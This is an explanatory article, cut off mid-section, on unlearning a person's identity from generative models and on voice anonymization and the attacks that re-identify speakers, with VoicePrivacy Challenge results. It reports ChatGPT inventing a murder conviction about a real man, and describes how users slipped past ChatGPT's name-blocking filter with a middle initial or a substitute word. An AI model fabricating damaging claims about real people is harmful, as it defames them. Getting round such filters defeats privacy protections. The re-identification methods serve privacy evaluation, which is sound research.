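# Locating and Removing a Specific Person's Identity in a Trained Generative Model

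## What it means to remove a person from a model

A generative model is a program that produces text, speech or images after training on many examples. Many of those examples concern real people, and the trained model can often reproduce details about them, such as their voice, their face or the town where they live. Removing a person means changing the model, or the software around it, so that it no longer reproduces these details for that person but otherwise works as before. Researchers use the term *unlearning* for the general task of making a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain material. The related term *concept erasure* refers to changes that prevent anyone from reading a chosen concept, such as a face, from the model or producing it with the model.

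Removing a person from a database is easy because deleting their row is enough, but a generative model has no rows. According to *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the European Union's privacy regulators, AI models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, only numbers that express probabilistic relationships in the training data. Personal information may still remain "absorbed" in those numbers, in the Board's word, and come out again. It is therefore an open question whether one person's information has a specific location in the model, and whether anyone can remove it without harming the rest.

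### Weights, layers, representations and probes

Nearly all current generative models are neural networks. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results on. If $h_l$ is the list of numbers that leaves layer $l$, then in the simplest case

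$$h_{l+1} = f(W_{l+1}\,h_l),$$

where $W_{l+1}$ is the table of weights belonging to the next layer and $f$ is the fixed function. Training consists of adjusting the weights, a little at a time. The EDPB gives the example of an image classifier: pixels go in, a label comes out, and training changes the weights until the right label comes out most of the time. After that the weights stay as they are, the same for every user and every input.

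The list $h_l$ is a *representation*, and it exists only while the network processes one input. When two speakers read the same sentence into the same network, their representations differ even though the weights are the same. If the representations differ in the same way from sentence to sentence, they carry the speaker's identity.

To test whether a layer's representation contains information about identity, a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier whose only input is that representation. For example, she might run recordings of forty people through the network, save the numbers at one layer, and train the probe to name the speaker from them. Guessing at random on new recordings would be right 2.5% of the time. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the layer contains a lot of information about who is speaking. A score of 3% means the probe found almost none, although a more powerful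 probe might find more.

### A voice, a face, a name with facts attached

In a speech generator, a person appears as a voice, whose pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm run through the whole recording regardless of the words. In an image generator, a person is a face, typically tied to a name because the training images had captions. In a language model, a person is a name and the information the model associates with it, some of which may be wrong.

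Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he was a father from Trondheim who had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The crime was invented, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and does have three sons, and noyb describes the age gap between the boys in the story as eerily close to the real one. In the complaint, noyb asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) until it produces accurate results about him.

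It is hard to say what an engineer should delete here. There may never have been a document about any such murder, and the model may have generated the story from patterns in similar stories. The true details, however, may well come from training data. The EDPB's account of personal data covers both the murder story and the true details, because it includes inaccurate information that a model infers statistically.

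### Why people ask

In the EU, the demand for removal has a legal basis in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people require an organisation, under certain conditions, to erase personal data about them. Under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) December 2024 opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of anyone in its training set, or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. A generator fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice cannot qualify. Where a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. Enforcement in 2026 is unsettled. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the decision was overturned in court, as Xu, Du and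 colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission now handles Holmen's complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026). The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a consultation draft in July, list measures against memorisation among the safeguards that developers can adopt. However, a leaked proposal before the EU's member states would presume that AI companies have an overriding interest in using personal data, according to *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation”* (2026) by noyb, which campaigns against the proposal. On 4 December 2026, the Irish regulator's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that it had been engaging with several global technology companies over AI agents and model training.

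### Two routes to a likeness

Training can leave a person's likeness in a model's weights. An image generator trained on thousands of captioned photographs of an actor will draw him when a user types his name, and a speech generator fine-tuned on one woman's recordings will produce speech that sounds like her. Neither model needs any more information about the person to do this.

A user can also supply the likeness. In *zero-shot cloning*, the user uploads a sample, often a few seconds of speech, and the model imitates a person it never trained on. Many such systems first use a recognition network to compute a *speaker embedding*, a short vector that represents the speaker's voice, and then generate new speech to match it. The identity comes from the sample and is present only in the representations computed for that request, while the weights contribute a general ability to imitate voices.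 Image generators can work similarly from a reference photograph, and a language model with web search can use pages about a person that it has just fetched. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen's first question, and noyb concedes that this may make a repetition less likely.

Before choosing a removal method, a developer has to establish whether the model learned the person's likeness in training or receives it as input. Changing the weights makes sense for a face learned in training. When a voice is supplied as a sample, the weights contain nothing personal to delete, so the developer has to make the system recognise that voice and treat it differently from all others. As a result, a model that held no record of the person before the removal request now holds one of sorts.

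Products built around a model may also keep documents, caches and memories of old conversations. Xu and colleagues argue that evidence of removal from the model is not enough to show that the deployed system has met a removal request.

### Deleting the question or deleting one answer

Treat "who is this?" as a variable $Z$ that has one value for each person. Anonymization deletes the whole variable. If it works perfectly, an attacker who holds the processed representation $h$ is no better off than one who holds nothing:

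$$P(Z = z \mid h) = P(Z = z) \quad \text{for every person } z.$$

A request from one person requires removing a single value of $Z$ while preserving the model's ability to distinguish everyone else. Engineers define the task with a *forget set*, the people or examples to remove, and a *retain set*, those the model must treat as before. *Collateral damage* is any harm to the model's treatment of the retain set or to its other abilities.

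Deleting the identity variable would technically satisfy a request to remove one person too, but a speech generator would then have one voice for everyone, and a language model could not tell one biography from another. Anonymization tends to damage traits correlated with identity, such as accent, age or emotion. Deleting one person can instead damage what the model has learned about similar or related people, such as a sister with a similar face, a namesake, or a husband whose own biography mentions her. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider it significantly harder to remove everything about an entity, such as an individual, than to remove particular texts, because of these links between entities. In practice, researchers usually represent the person as a set of texts anyway and remove those, so the quality of the set limits the quality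 of the removal.

### What "located" can mean

A claim that identity sits in layer 9 of a network could rest on either of two kinds of evidence. A probe might predict the speaker's name from the representation at layer 9, or an experimenter might alter only that representation and find that the voice in the output changes.

A probe can show that information is present in a layer, but later layers may not use it. In a speech recogniser, for example, a layer can carry plenty of information about who is talking while the transcript depends only on the words, so deleting the speaker information there would not change the transcript. An intervention can show that the output depends on a part of the model, but not that this part stores the information. Similarly, cutting the cable to a loudspeaker silences the singer, though the cable does not store the song. Experiments are more convincing when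 they make a specific change, such as swapping one speaker for another while keeping the words intact, because mere damage would spoil both the voice and the words.

Causal evidence matters more for removal than evidence that a person's identity can be read from the model, at least when the aim is to stop the model from producing that person. If the aim is to stop an eavesdropper from identifying the person, readability is the problem, whether or not the model uses the information.

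### What "removed" can mean

The weakest meaning is a block at the output. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reproduced the error, even with a request to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and found the same behaviour for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists three more names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official. Scorza had written publicly about using the GDPR to have his data deleted, and OpenAI apparently met his request by blocking his name.

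Zittrain investigated his own case in an essay reprinted in the *2024-2025 Update* of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). When asked who founded the Center, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. When pressed, it started again and then stopped abruptly. It worked normally if the answer included his middle initial, or if the user told it to write "banana" in place of his name. This suggests that a separate filter checks the text for a particular string of letters after the model has written it. OpenAI told him that it had added the patch in early 2023 and that it blocked a tiny number of names because of privacy requests or persistent fabrications. "David Mayer" was on the list by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that this name worked again within days while the others stayed blocked.

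The filter removed nothing from the model. It matched a name rather than a specific person, so it affected everyone named David Mayer, and the error message drew far more attention to the names than they would otherwise have had. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can reduce risk once a model is in use. But it also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model when they judge anonymity, and anyone who has the weights can run them without the filter.

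*Suppression* goes deeper. Here the developer changes the weights, and the model itself now declines to answer, or draws a stranger when a user types the name. From outside this can look like complete success. Some unlearning methods work by optimization, which means adjusting the weights step by step to lower a score. Most of these, according to Xu and colleagues, search for new weights $\vartheta$ that make a sum of this form small:

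$$J(\vartheta) = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega(\vartheta, \theta).$$

$L_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and $L_r$ is low when it does well on the retain set. $\Omega$ penalises straying from the original weights $\theta$, and the three coefficients weight these terms. When $L_f$ depends only on outputs, the formula does not distinguish a model that has lost the information from one that still has it but no longer shows it. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that refusal alone does not establish removal. To tell the two cases apart, researchers use recovery tests, in which they try to bring the material back.

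The strictest definition of removal compares the unlearned model with a *retrained reference model*, which a developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance (a random starting point, a random order of examples), so two correct retrainings produce different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as the retrained ones, and giving the same answers to a list of test questions is not enough.

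This standard is mostly unattainable for large language models. Qiu and colleagues call full retraining generally infeasible at that scale, and outside auditors do not have the training data. Some developers prepare for deletions by splitting the data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model. They can then retrain from a version that was never trained on the deleted examples. This guarantees removal, but it cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Experimenters can make retraining practical by using small models, or by fine-tuning a model on invented people and then removing some of them.

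Even with unlimited computing power, retraining without a person's data would be a poor standard for some requests. It requires a list of everything in the training data that contributed to the model's picture of the person, and nobody can draw up that list for someone like Holmen. A retrained model would probably still describe him as Norwegian because of his name, and it might still generate a false claim that he committed a crime. The standard fails outright for cloned voices, because a model retrained without a speaker's recordings can still imitate that speaker from a sample.

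## How voice anonymization separates a speaker from speech, and how it is scored

Voice anonymizers keep a person's words but replace the voice, which is the opposite of what zero-shot cloning aims to do. A call centre, for example, could use one to let an outside company analyse its calls without revealing who the callers are.

Voice anonymization is a good test of whether a speaker's identity sits in one replaceable part of a representation, although it hides everyone rather than one chosen person. Researchers can count how often an attacker still matches a processed recording to the right speaker. Most of these counts come from the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public competitions that began in 2020. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) organised the third edition in 2024 and received 36 systems from 13 teams. Each system had to hide the speaker of every utterance while preserving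 the words and the speaker's emotional state.

### The standard pipeline

The organisers supplied six baseline systems. B1, the first of them, follows the classic design and starts by extracting three things from a recording. The first is the representation at one narrow layer of a speech-recognition network, 256 numbers for each short slice of sound. These numbers are supposed to describe the content, meaning which speech sounds occur. The second is pitch, which a tracker measures as how fast the vocal folds vibrate from moment to moment. The third is an x-vector, a speaker embedding of 512 numbers that a speaker-recognition network computes from the utterance.

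B1 changes only the x-vector. From a pool of x-vectors that belong to other people, it finds the 200 that lie farthest from the original, draws a random set $S$ of 100 from these, and averages them:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The result describes a *pseudo-speaker*, a voice that need not match any real person. B1 draws again for each utterance, so two sentences from the same caller usually come out in different voices. A synthesiser turns the content, the original pitch and the new x-vector into audio.

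This design depends on *disentanglement*, the degree to which a representation keeps two kinds of information apart. If the x-vector held all the information about the speaker, an attacker could only guess who was speaking after it was swapped. But the content features and the pitch also carry identity, and the synthesiser reproduces some of it in the new voice. Researchers use the term *leakage* for identity information that an attacker can still read where it was supposed to be absent.

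### Letting less through

Later designs restrict what the content representation can carry. Baseline B5 uses *vector quantization*. Its speech-recognition network has a fixed list $C$ of permitted vectors, and the system replaces each representation $h$ with the nearest one on the list:

$$q(h) = \arg\min_{c \in C} \lVert h - c \rVert .$$

Two people pronounce the same vowel slightly differently, but if both versions are closest to the same entry in the list, the difference disappears. A shorter list removes more information about the speaker but risks merging sounds that distinguish words. B5 then adds the original pitch and synthesises the speech in the voice of one of 247 training speakers.

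Neural codecs take quantization further. A codec is a network that compresses audio into a sequence of whole numbers, or tokens, and rebuilds the sound from them. Baseline B4 extracts one sequence of tokens for the content and places a sample of another speaker's acoustic tokens after it. A language model continues the sequence, producing acoustic tokens for the original words in the other speaker's voice, and the codec converts these to sound. A competing team trained its own codec to separate speaker, content and pitch, with extra training to preserve emotion. The two versions of this system, T10-1 and T10-2, build their pseudo-speaker from an average voice $\bar{s}$ and a random one $\hat{s}$:

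$$s_{\text{anon}} = \alpha\,\bar{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{s}.$$

T10-1 uses $\alpha = 0.9$. T10-2 uses 0.8, which makes the voice more random and raises the measured privacy at some cost in quality.

The most drastic approach keeps only the words. In system T8-1, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the utterance and a text-to-speech program reads the transcript aloud, so the speaker's choice of words survives but the melody and timing do not. Baseline B3, a milder version, reduces the speech to a phonetic transcription but also passes on the original duration of each speech sound, along with its pitch and energy after multiplying them by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4.

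Some systems do not use a separate speaker embedding for the original voice. T8-2 represents a recording as a series of short frames and replaces each frame with the average of the four most similar frames from another speaker. The new frames should contain nearly the same speech sounds in the other person's voice. For each utterance, T8-5, from the same team, randomly chooses between this method and transcription.

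### The equal error rate

To score an anonymizer, the organisers give an attacker pairs consisting of an anonymized recording and a speaker of whom the attacker has samples. The attacker is a speaker-recognition program that computes a similarity score for each pair and accepts it as a match if the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. It can make two kinds of error. The miss rate $P_{\text{miss}}(\theta)$ is the share of same-speaker pairs that it rejects, and the false-alarm rate $P_{\text{fa}}(\theta)$ is the share of different-speaker pairs that it accepts. Raising the threshold increases misses and reduces false alarms. The *equal error rate* (EER) is their common value at the threshold where they meet:

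$$\text{EER} = P_{\text{miss}}(\theta_{\text{EER}}) = P_{\text{fa}}(\theta_{\text{EER}}).$$

Suppose an attacker scores 10 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs. At one threshold, the attacker rejects 3 of the same-speaker pairs and accepts 30 of the different-speaker pairs. Both error rates are 30%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 30%. An attacker who learned nothing from the recordings would have an EER of about 50%, and one who always found the right speaker would have an EER of 0%. A higher EER means better privacy, at least against that attacker.

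The EER does not measure how likely an accepted match is to be correct. In the example, the attacker accepts 37 pairs, but only 7 are real matches. With a million candidates, the same error rate would produce about 300,000 false matches for a single recording. At an EER of 30%, it can therefore be hard to identify a stranger among many candidates, but a match can still be useful evidence for someone who already suspects a particular colleague.

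### An attacker who owns the anonymizer

The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A naive attacker compares the anonymized recording with ordinary recordings of the suspects, and almost any change of voice will disrupt the comparison. A better-informed attacker first runs the suspects' recordings through the same anonymizer. The *semi-informed* attacker, which VoicePrivacy used for its 2024 scores, also retrains the speaker-recognition network on the anonymizer's output. According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024), this attacker lacks only the random numbers that the anonymizer drew for each utterance.

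The 2024 procedure starts with 104,014 utterances by 921 people reading audiobooks. The anonymizer processes all of them, and a standard speaker-recognition network called ECAPA-TDNN learns from the processed versions to tell the 921 readers apart. The attacker then anonymizes several samples of each suspect's speech, computes an embedding for each sample, and averages these into one embedding per suspect. The attacker scores a suspect against an anonymized test recording by measuring the angle between the suspect's average embedding and the recording's embedding.

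Retraining helps the attacker because its network learns to ignore what the anonymizer randomises and rely on what remains. Baseline B2, for example, shifts the voice's resonances with signal processing and uses no neural network. Its EER against the retrained attacker was 4.5%, nearly the same as for unprocessed speech.

The attacker is in effect a probe, and it may fail only because it is too weak. A system's actual protection is the lowest EER that any attacker with the permitted knowledge could achieve, so every measured EER is an upper estimate of that protection.

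### Privacy and emotion in the 2024 results

The organisers tested emotion with a recogniser that chooses between neutral, sad, angry and happy. Their score is the share of recordings it gets right in each class, averaged over the four classes, so guessing gives 25%. For the words, they counted the errors that a speech recogniser makes on the anonymized audio, as a percentage of the words spoken. Tomashenko and colleagues report these test results for the original speech and for eight of the systems:

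| System | What carries the content | EER | Emotion score | Word errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original speech | Unprocessed audio | 4.6% | 71.1% | 1.9% |
| B1 | Continuous recogniser features | 6.1% | 42.8% | 2.9% |
| B3 | Phonetic transcription with altered pitch | 27.3% | 37.6% | 4.4% |
| B4 | Codec tokens | 30.3% | 42.8% | 5.9% |
| B5 | Quantized recogniser features | 34.3% | 38.2% | 4.4% |
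| T9 | Blended frames from other speakers | 34.5% | 61.0% | 2.4% |
| T10-2 | Codec with separated speaker and content | 40.4% | 60.8% | 3.2% |
| T8-5 | Random choice of text or replaced frames | 41.3% | 47.1% | 3.2% |
| T8-1 | Text alone | 49.5% | 30.6% | 3.8% |

Replacing the x-vector in B1 raised the EER by only 1.5 percentage points, which is the clearest evidence that the embedding does not hold all of a speaker's identity. B5, which quantizes the content features, raised the EER far more. But B5 also uses a larger recognition network and chooses the new voice differently, so the gain can't all be attributed to quantization.

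Transcription leaves the attacker almost guessing and the emotion recogniser doing not much better than chance. The recogniser did especially badly on sadness in T8-1's output, with an accuracy near zero. One team tried to restore emotion in a transcription system, T30-2, by feeding it pitch information from the original recording. It scored slightly worse on all three measures, with an EER of 46.3% and an emotion score of 29.4%.

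Pitch and rhythm express emotion and also differ from person to person, so hiding the speaker makes emotion harder to preserve. But in the table, systems that lose more emotion do not consistently gain more privacy. B1 destroyed much of the emotion and gained almost no privacy. T9 matched B5's EER while scoring 23 points higher on emotion. It blends frames from other speakers into new templates and separately gives the synthesiser emotion features taken from the original recording. Much of the emotion loss in the weaker systems therefore seems to come from poor design. Some may also come from the test itself, because the emotion recogniser was trained only on unprocessed speech and could misclassify the emotion in an unfamiliar synthetic voice that a human listener would understand.

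The privacy and emotion scores also come from different recordings. The EER and word errors are measured on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, while emotion is measured on IEMOCAP, which has only ten actors. The scores therefore don't measure how well these systems hide the identity of an angry or tearful speaker.

T10-2 has the best reported compromise in the highest privacy category, which requires an EER of at least 40%. The challenge rules required each team to anonymize the attacker's training data exactly as it anonymized the test recordings, with an independent draw for every utterance. According to Tomashenko and colleagues, T10-1 and T10-2 did not fully comply, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated their EERs.

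The paper is inconsistent about which system was the second to break the rules among the six that reached this category. It names T12-5, a variant of B5 with smoother pitch, in its discussion of the results, but marks T25-1 in its list of systems. T25-1 used an emotion recogniser trained on IEMOCAP, the emotion test corpus. When its team substituted a permitted recogniser, the EER was 42.8% and the emotion score 50.1%, so that violation made little difference.

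### What stronger attackers achieved

An attacker that guesses at random on every pair would score an EER of 50% even on unprotected speech, so a weak attacker can make anonymization look more effective than it is. Evaluators can easily weaken the attacker by accident, for example by training it on data that do not match the test recordings, or by using a network that is too small or unable to use the cues that remain. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) documents published results that exaggerate privacy protection by up to 74% in relative terms, and introduces a check for untrustworthy evaluations.

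To find out how far this affected their own results, the VoicePrivacy organisers ran a reverse competition in which participants attacked seven anonymizers (baselines B3, B4 and B5 and entries T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25–44% of its original value.

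One team had the best attack on six of the seven anonymization systems. It took a speaker-recognition network pretrained on ordinary speech and adapted it to each system with a small set of additional weights. A different attacker did best against the seventh system, T8-5. It trained on a mixture of datasets and used a separate statistical model to compare embeddings.

The organisers' two papers disagree on how much protection was left. The 2025 paper puts the EER of the best methods above 25%. The 2026 paper gives at least 20% in its discussion and less than 20% in its conclusion, in both cases for the four competition entries. The published numbers settle part of the question:

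| System | EER with the original attacker | EER with the best challenge attacker |
|---|---:|---:|
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 17–23% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 19–26% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | about 27% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 22–30% |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25–32% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 24–32% |

The B3 figure is the winning test result listed in *VoxATtack* (2025). For T8-5, *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024) gives a reduction of 14.71%. This must mean percentage points, since a relative reduction of that size would fall outside the organisers' range of 25–44%. The other rows are calculated from that range and the organisers' limit of 18 points. On these numbers, no attacker in the challenge could have pushed any of the four competition entries below about 22%, so the statement in the 2026 conclusion appears to be a mistake. "Above 25%" is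 true of T8-5 but not of all seven systems, because B3 fell to 20.5%.

The results fell further after the challenge. *VoxATtack* combines a speaker-recognition network with a language model that reads the transcripts, and it beat the winning attackers on all seven systems once its developers added altered copies of the recordings to its training data. Its EER, averaged over the development and test recordings, was 20.6% against T10-2 and 27.2% against T25-1. The original attacker had averaged 41.1% against T10-2 on the same recordings, so about half of that system's apparent protection was due to the attacker's weakness.

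The organisers did not test T8-1 against these attackers because they excluded systems that transcribe speech and read it aloud, so its 49.5% score comes from the original attacker alone. They also left out T9, which balanced privacy and emotion well, because only entries with an EER of at least 40% qualified.

### People whom the average hides

A stronger attacker does not cure every weakness of the EER, which averages over everyone at a single threshold. Imagine that an anonymizer protects nine speakers in ten perfectly and fails completely for the tenth, whose recordings always receive the highest scores. For the other nine the attacker can only guess. If it accepts a share $f$ of the different-speaker pairs, it misses a share $0.9(1-f)$ of the same-speaker pairs, and the two are equal at

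$$f = \frac{0.9}{1.9} \approx 47\%.$$

An EER of 47% looks close to perfect, even though one speaker in ten has no protection. An attacker who wanted only matches they could be sure of would set a very strict threshold, identify that tenth of the speakers, and ignore the rest.

*VoxGuard* (2025) recommends measuring how many true matches an attacker finds while keeping false alarms very rare. Its experiments indicate that the equal error rate (EER) substantially understates leakage. Simple attacks also recovered speakers' gender and accent with near-perfect accuracy after anonymization. A system can therefore hide a speaker's individual voice and still reveal traits that could identify them, such as an accent that only one member of a small group has.

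Another approach is to rank candidates. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) counted how often the true speaker was among an attacker's 50 best guesses. This happened 45% of the time for the weakest system tested, while attacks on the best system did only slightly better than chance. An investigator with other evidence could check 50 names, even if the voice alone would never identify the right one.

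These measures are closer to the questions European privacy regulators ask about anonymous data, which include whether anyone can single out a person or link two records about them. The EER does not directly measure either risk.

### The 2026 challenge

The organisers replaced their attacker for the fourth edition. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes the new one. It starts from WavLM, a large speech network pretrained on 94,000 hours of audio, then trains on about 9,000 hours of speech from voice-conversion systems, and finally on the output of the anonymizer under attack. Teams had until 30 June 2026 to submit results for presentation at a workshop alongside Interspeech in Sydney.

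The plan predates those entries, but it contains new scores for the old baselines. The EER fell from 27.3% to 16.9% for B3, from 30.3% to 14.3% for B4 and from 34.3% to 21.3% for B5, although the anonymizers had not changed. B4 protected speakers better than B3 in 2024 but worse in the new results, so a weak attacker can distort the ranking of systems as well as their scores. Part of the decline may be because the 2026 test includes pairs of a man and a woman, which an attacker can reject more easily if the anonymized voice still reveals gender. On unprocessed speech, though, the EER dropped only from 4.6% to 3.9%.

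A second track covers French, Spanish, English and German. Two of its baselines transcribe the speech and synthesise it again in an artificial voice, differing only in how they handle pitch, energy and timing. BM2 keeps the original timing and alters the original pitch and energy, whereas BM3 generates all three from the transcript. Their average EERs are 11.8% and 40.5%, so most of BM2's leakage depends on these features of the original speech. BM3's EER is between 45% and 48% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English, where some information that identifies the speaker evidently survives transcription.

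## Where a speaker's identity remains after the voice is replaced

BM3's English score suggests that a person can be recognised from speech that contains nothing of their voice. Most anonymizers pass on more than a transcript, namely content features, pitch and usually the length of every speech sound. Researchers have tested how well each of these identifies a speaker, and how well word choice does.

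### Content features and pitch

An attack on the finished audio measures how much of the speaker's identity remains, but not which stream carried it. In *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one stream at a time. The probe was a speaker-recognition network that tried to name the original speaker of recordings from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobooks.

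Given a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency over time, the probe identified the speaker 94.3% of the time. Given only the pitch, a single number per moment, it was right 78.7% of the time. Given the content features from an x-vector system built like B1, it was right 84.7% of the time. Those features were meant to describe only speech sounds, but they identified the speaker nearly as well as the spectrogram did, which helps explain why replacing the x-vector in B1 protected people so little.

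The probe named the speaker from quantized content features, as in B5, only 16.5% of the time. B5's list of permitted vectors has 48 entries, according to *Pinhole Effect on Linkability and Dispersion in Speaker Anonymization* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A standard English pronouncing dictionary distinguishes 39 speech sounds, so the list leaves little room for individual ways of pronouncing them. A third system replaces the raw pitch with learned features for prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. The probe named the speaker from these prosody features 36.9% of the time.

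These scores are more useful for comparing streams than as absolute measures. The LibriTTS test sets contain different people from the training sets, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how a probe trained to identify the speakers in one group could identify those in the other. Because the recordings are audiobooks, the probe may also have identified the book from the content features.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a simpler probe. In *LiveAnon*, they trained a linear classifier to identify the speaker from among 40 people, using the content features of two systems that anonymize live speech. The classifier was right 28.75% of the time for their own system, LiveAnon, and 32.5% for an older one, Stream-Voice-Anon, where chance is 2.5%. These scores are close, but against a retrained attacker LiveAnon's equal error rate (EER) was 32.3% and the older system's was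 only 15.9%. How much identity reaches the listener depends on what the synthesiser does with the features, so a probe of one stream cannot predict it well. LiveAnon's features also revealed more about emotion, so keeping emotion did not require keeping more of the speaker's identity.

How much of the speaker's identity remains also depends on which layer supplies the features. Li, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Speaker Disentanglement of Speech Pre-trained Models via Interpretability*, gave a classifier both content features and a speaker embedding, then calculated the share of its decision that came from the content features. In HuBERT Large, a widely used speech network, that share rose from 11.0% at layer 18 to 18.8% at layer 21, so developers can't assume that identity fades steadily towards the later layers.

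Accent is part of what remains in the content features. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) attacked the codec system B4 with two recognition networks, neither retrained on anonymized speech. The network that relies mainly on timbre, the tone colour of a voice, had an EER of 49.5%, while the one designed to pick up rhythm, accent and speaking style had an EER of 32.0%. A separate classifier, choosing among 13 English accents, identified the speaker's accent correctly 57% of the time in original speech, 28% after B4 and 7.7% after B5, which is chance level.

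Bakari and colleagues nevertheless consider B5 unfair to Canadians, because the classifier still recognised 56% of them and almost nobody from most other groups. This difference may not be leakage. If B5 makes nearly everyone sound North American, a classifier that labels most speakers Canadian will be right about many Canadians without having learned anything about them.

### Training against the pinhole effect

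Lee and colleagues found that giving everyone the same new voice hides identity less well than drawing a new voice for each utterance, even though the shared voice makes all the recordings sound alike. With B5, the attacker's EER was 32.2% for one shared voice and 34.2% for a new voice per utterance. They compare the shared voice to a pinhole. Light from every lamp passes through the same hole, but the light from each lamp lands in its own patch on the far wall. Similarly, what remains of a speaker's identity keeps that person's anonymized utterances close together.

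The anonymized speech no longer resembled the original voice. When the attacker compared it with ordinary recordings of the suspects, the EER was about 49% under both strategies. But an attacker who had several anonymized recordings could still link those from the same person.

Liu and colleagues use this clustering as a training signal. They run utterances from several speakers through the anonymizer with one shared new voice, and a recognition network computes an embedding $e_{s,n}$ for the $n$-th utterance of speaker $s$. Let $\mu_s$ be the average embedding of that speaker's $N_s$ utterances, and $\mu$ the average over everyone. The spread between speakers and the spread within speakers are

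$$R_b = \sum_s N_s(\mu_s-\mu)(\mu_s-\mu)^\top, \qquad R_w = \sum_s\sum_n (e_{s,n}-\mu_s)(e_{s,n}-\mu_s)^\top,$$

and the *pinhole loss* is their ratio,

$$L_{\text{pinhole}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top R_b W)}{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top R_w W)}.$$

The matrix $W$ gives the directions in which the speakers are easiest to tell apart, and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the spread along them. In an example with one direction and two speakers, one speaker's two utterances lie at 1 and 3 and the other's at 7 and 9. The spread between speakers is 36, the spread within them is 4, and the loss is 36/4 = 9. If training moves the first pair to 3 and 7 and the second to 4 and 8, the loss falls to 1/16, and it is hard to tell from the positions who spoke.

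Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the parts of each anonymizer that produce the content features, the learned prosody and the final audio, keeping the original training goals so that the speech stayed intelligible. The probe's accuracy on content features then fell from 84.7% to 44.4% in the x-vector system and from 16.5% to 3.6% in the quantized one. On learned prosody it fell from 36.9% to 9.3% (the published table misprints this 27.6-point drop as 37.6). With randomly chosen new voices, the EER rose from 13.3% to 27.2% for the x-vector system and from 33.4% to 43.4% for the quantized one. Word errors and emotion scores hardly changed.

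Much of the speaker information in the content features was therefore not needed to convey the words. The raw pitch comes from the original recording, so fine-tuning cannot change it, and it identifies speakers as well as before. The quantized system passes this pitch on, yet it reached an EER of 43.4%. The fine-tuned synthesiser may mask the speaker information in the pitch, or the attacker may have failed to use it. The loss, the probe and the attacker all rely on the same type of recognition network, ECAPA-TDNN, so the training may mainly have removed what that type can detect. Liu and colleagues did not try the stronger attackers that had halved the apparent protection of other systems.

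### How long each sound lasts

All six baselines of the 2024 challenge left the timing of speech unchanged. In *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024) built an attack that uses timing alone. For each speaker, they measured the average duration of each phone, meaning each distinct speech sound. To compare two speakers, they divided the shorter average by the longer one for every phone $k$, which gives a ratio $r_k$ of at most 1. The distance between the speakers is one minus the mean of these ratios,

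$$\rho = 1 - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of phones. If one person holds a vowel for 80 milliseconds and another for 100, that vowel contributes a ratio of 0.8. Two people with identical timing have a distance of zero.

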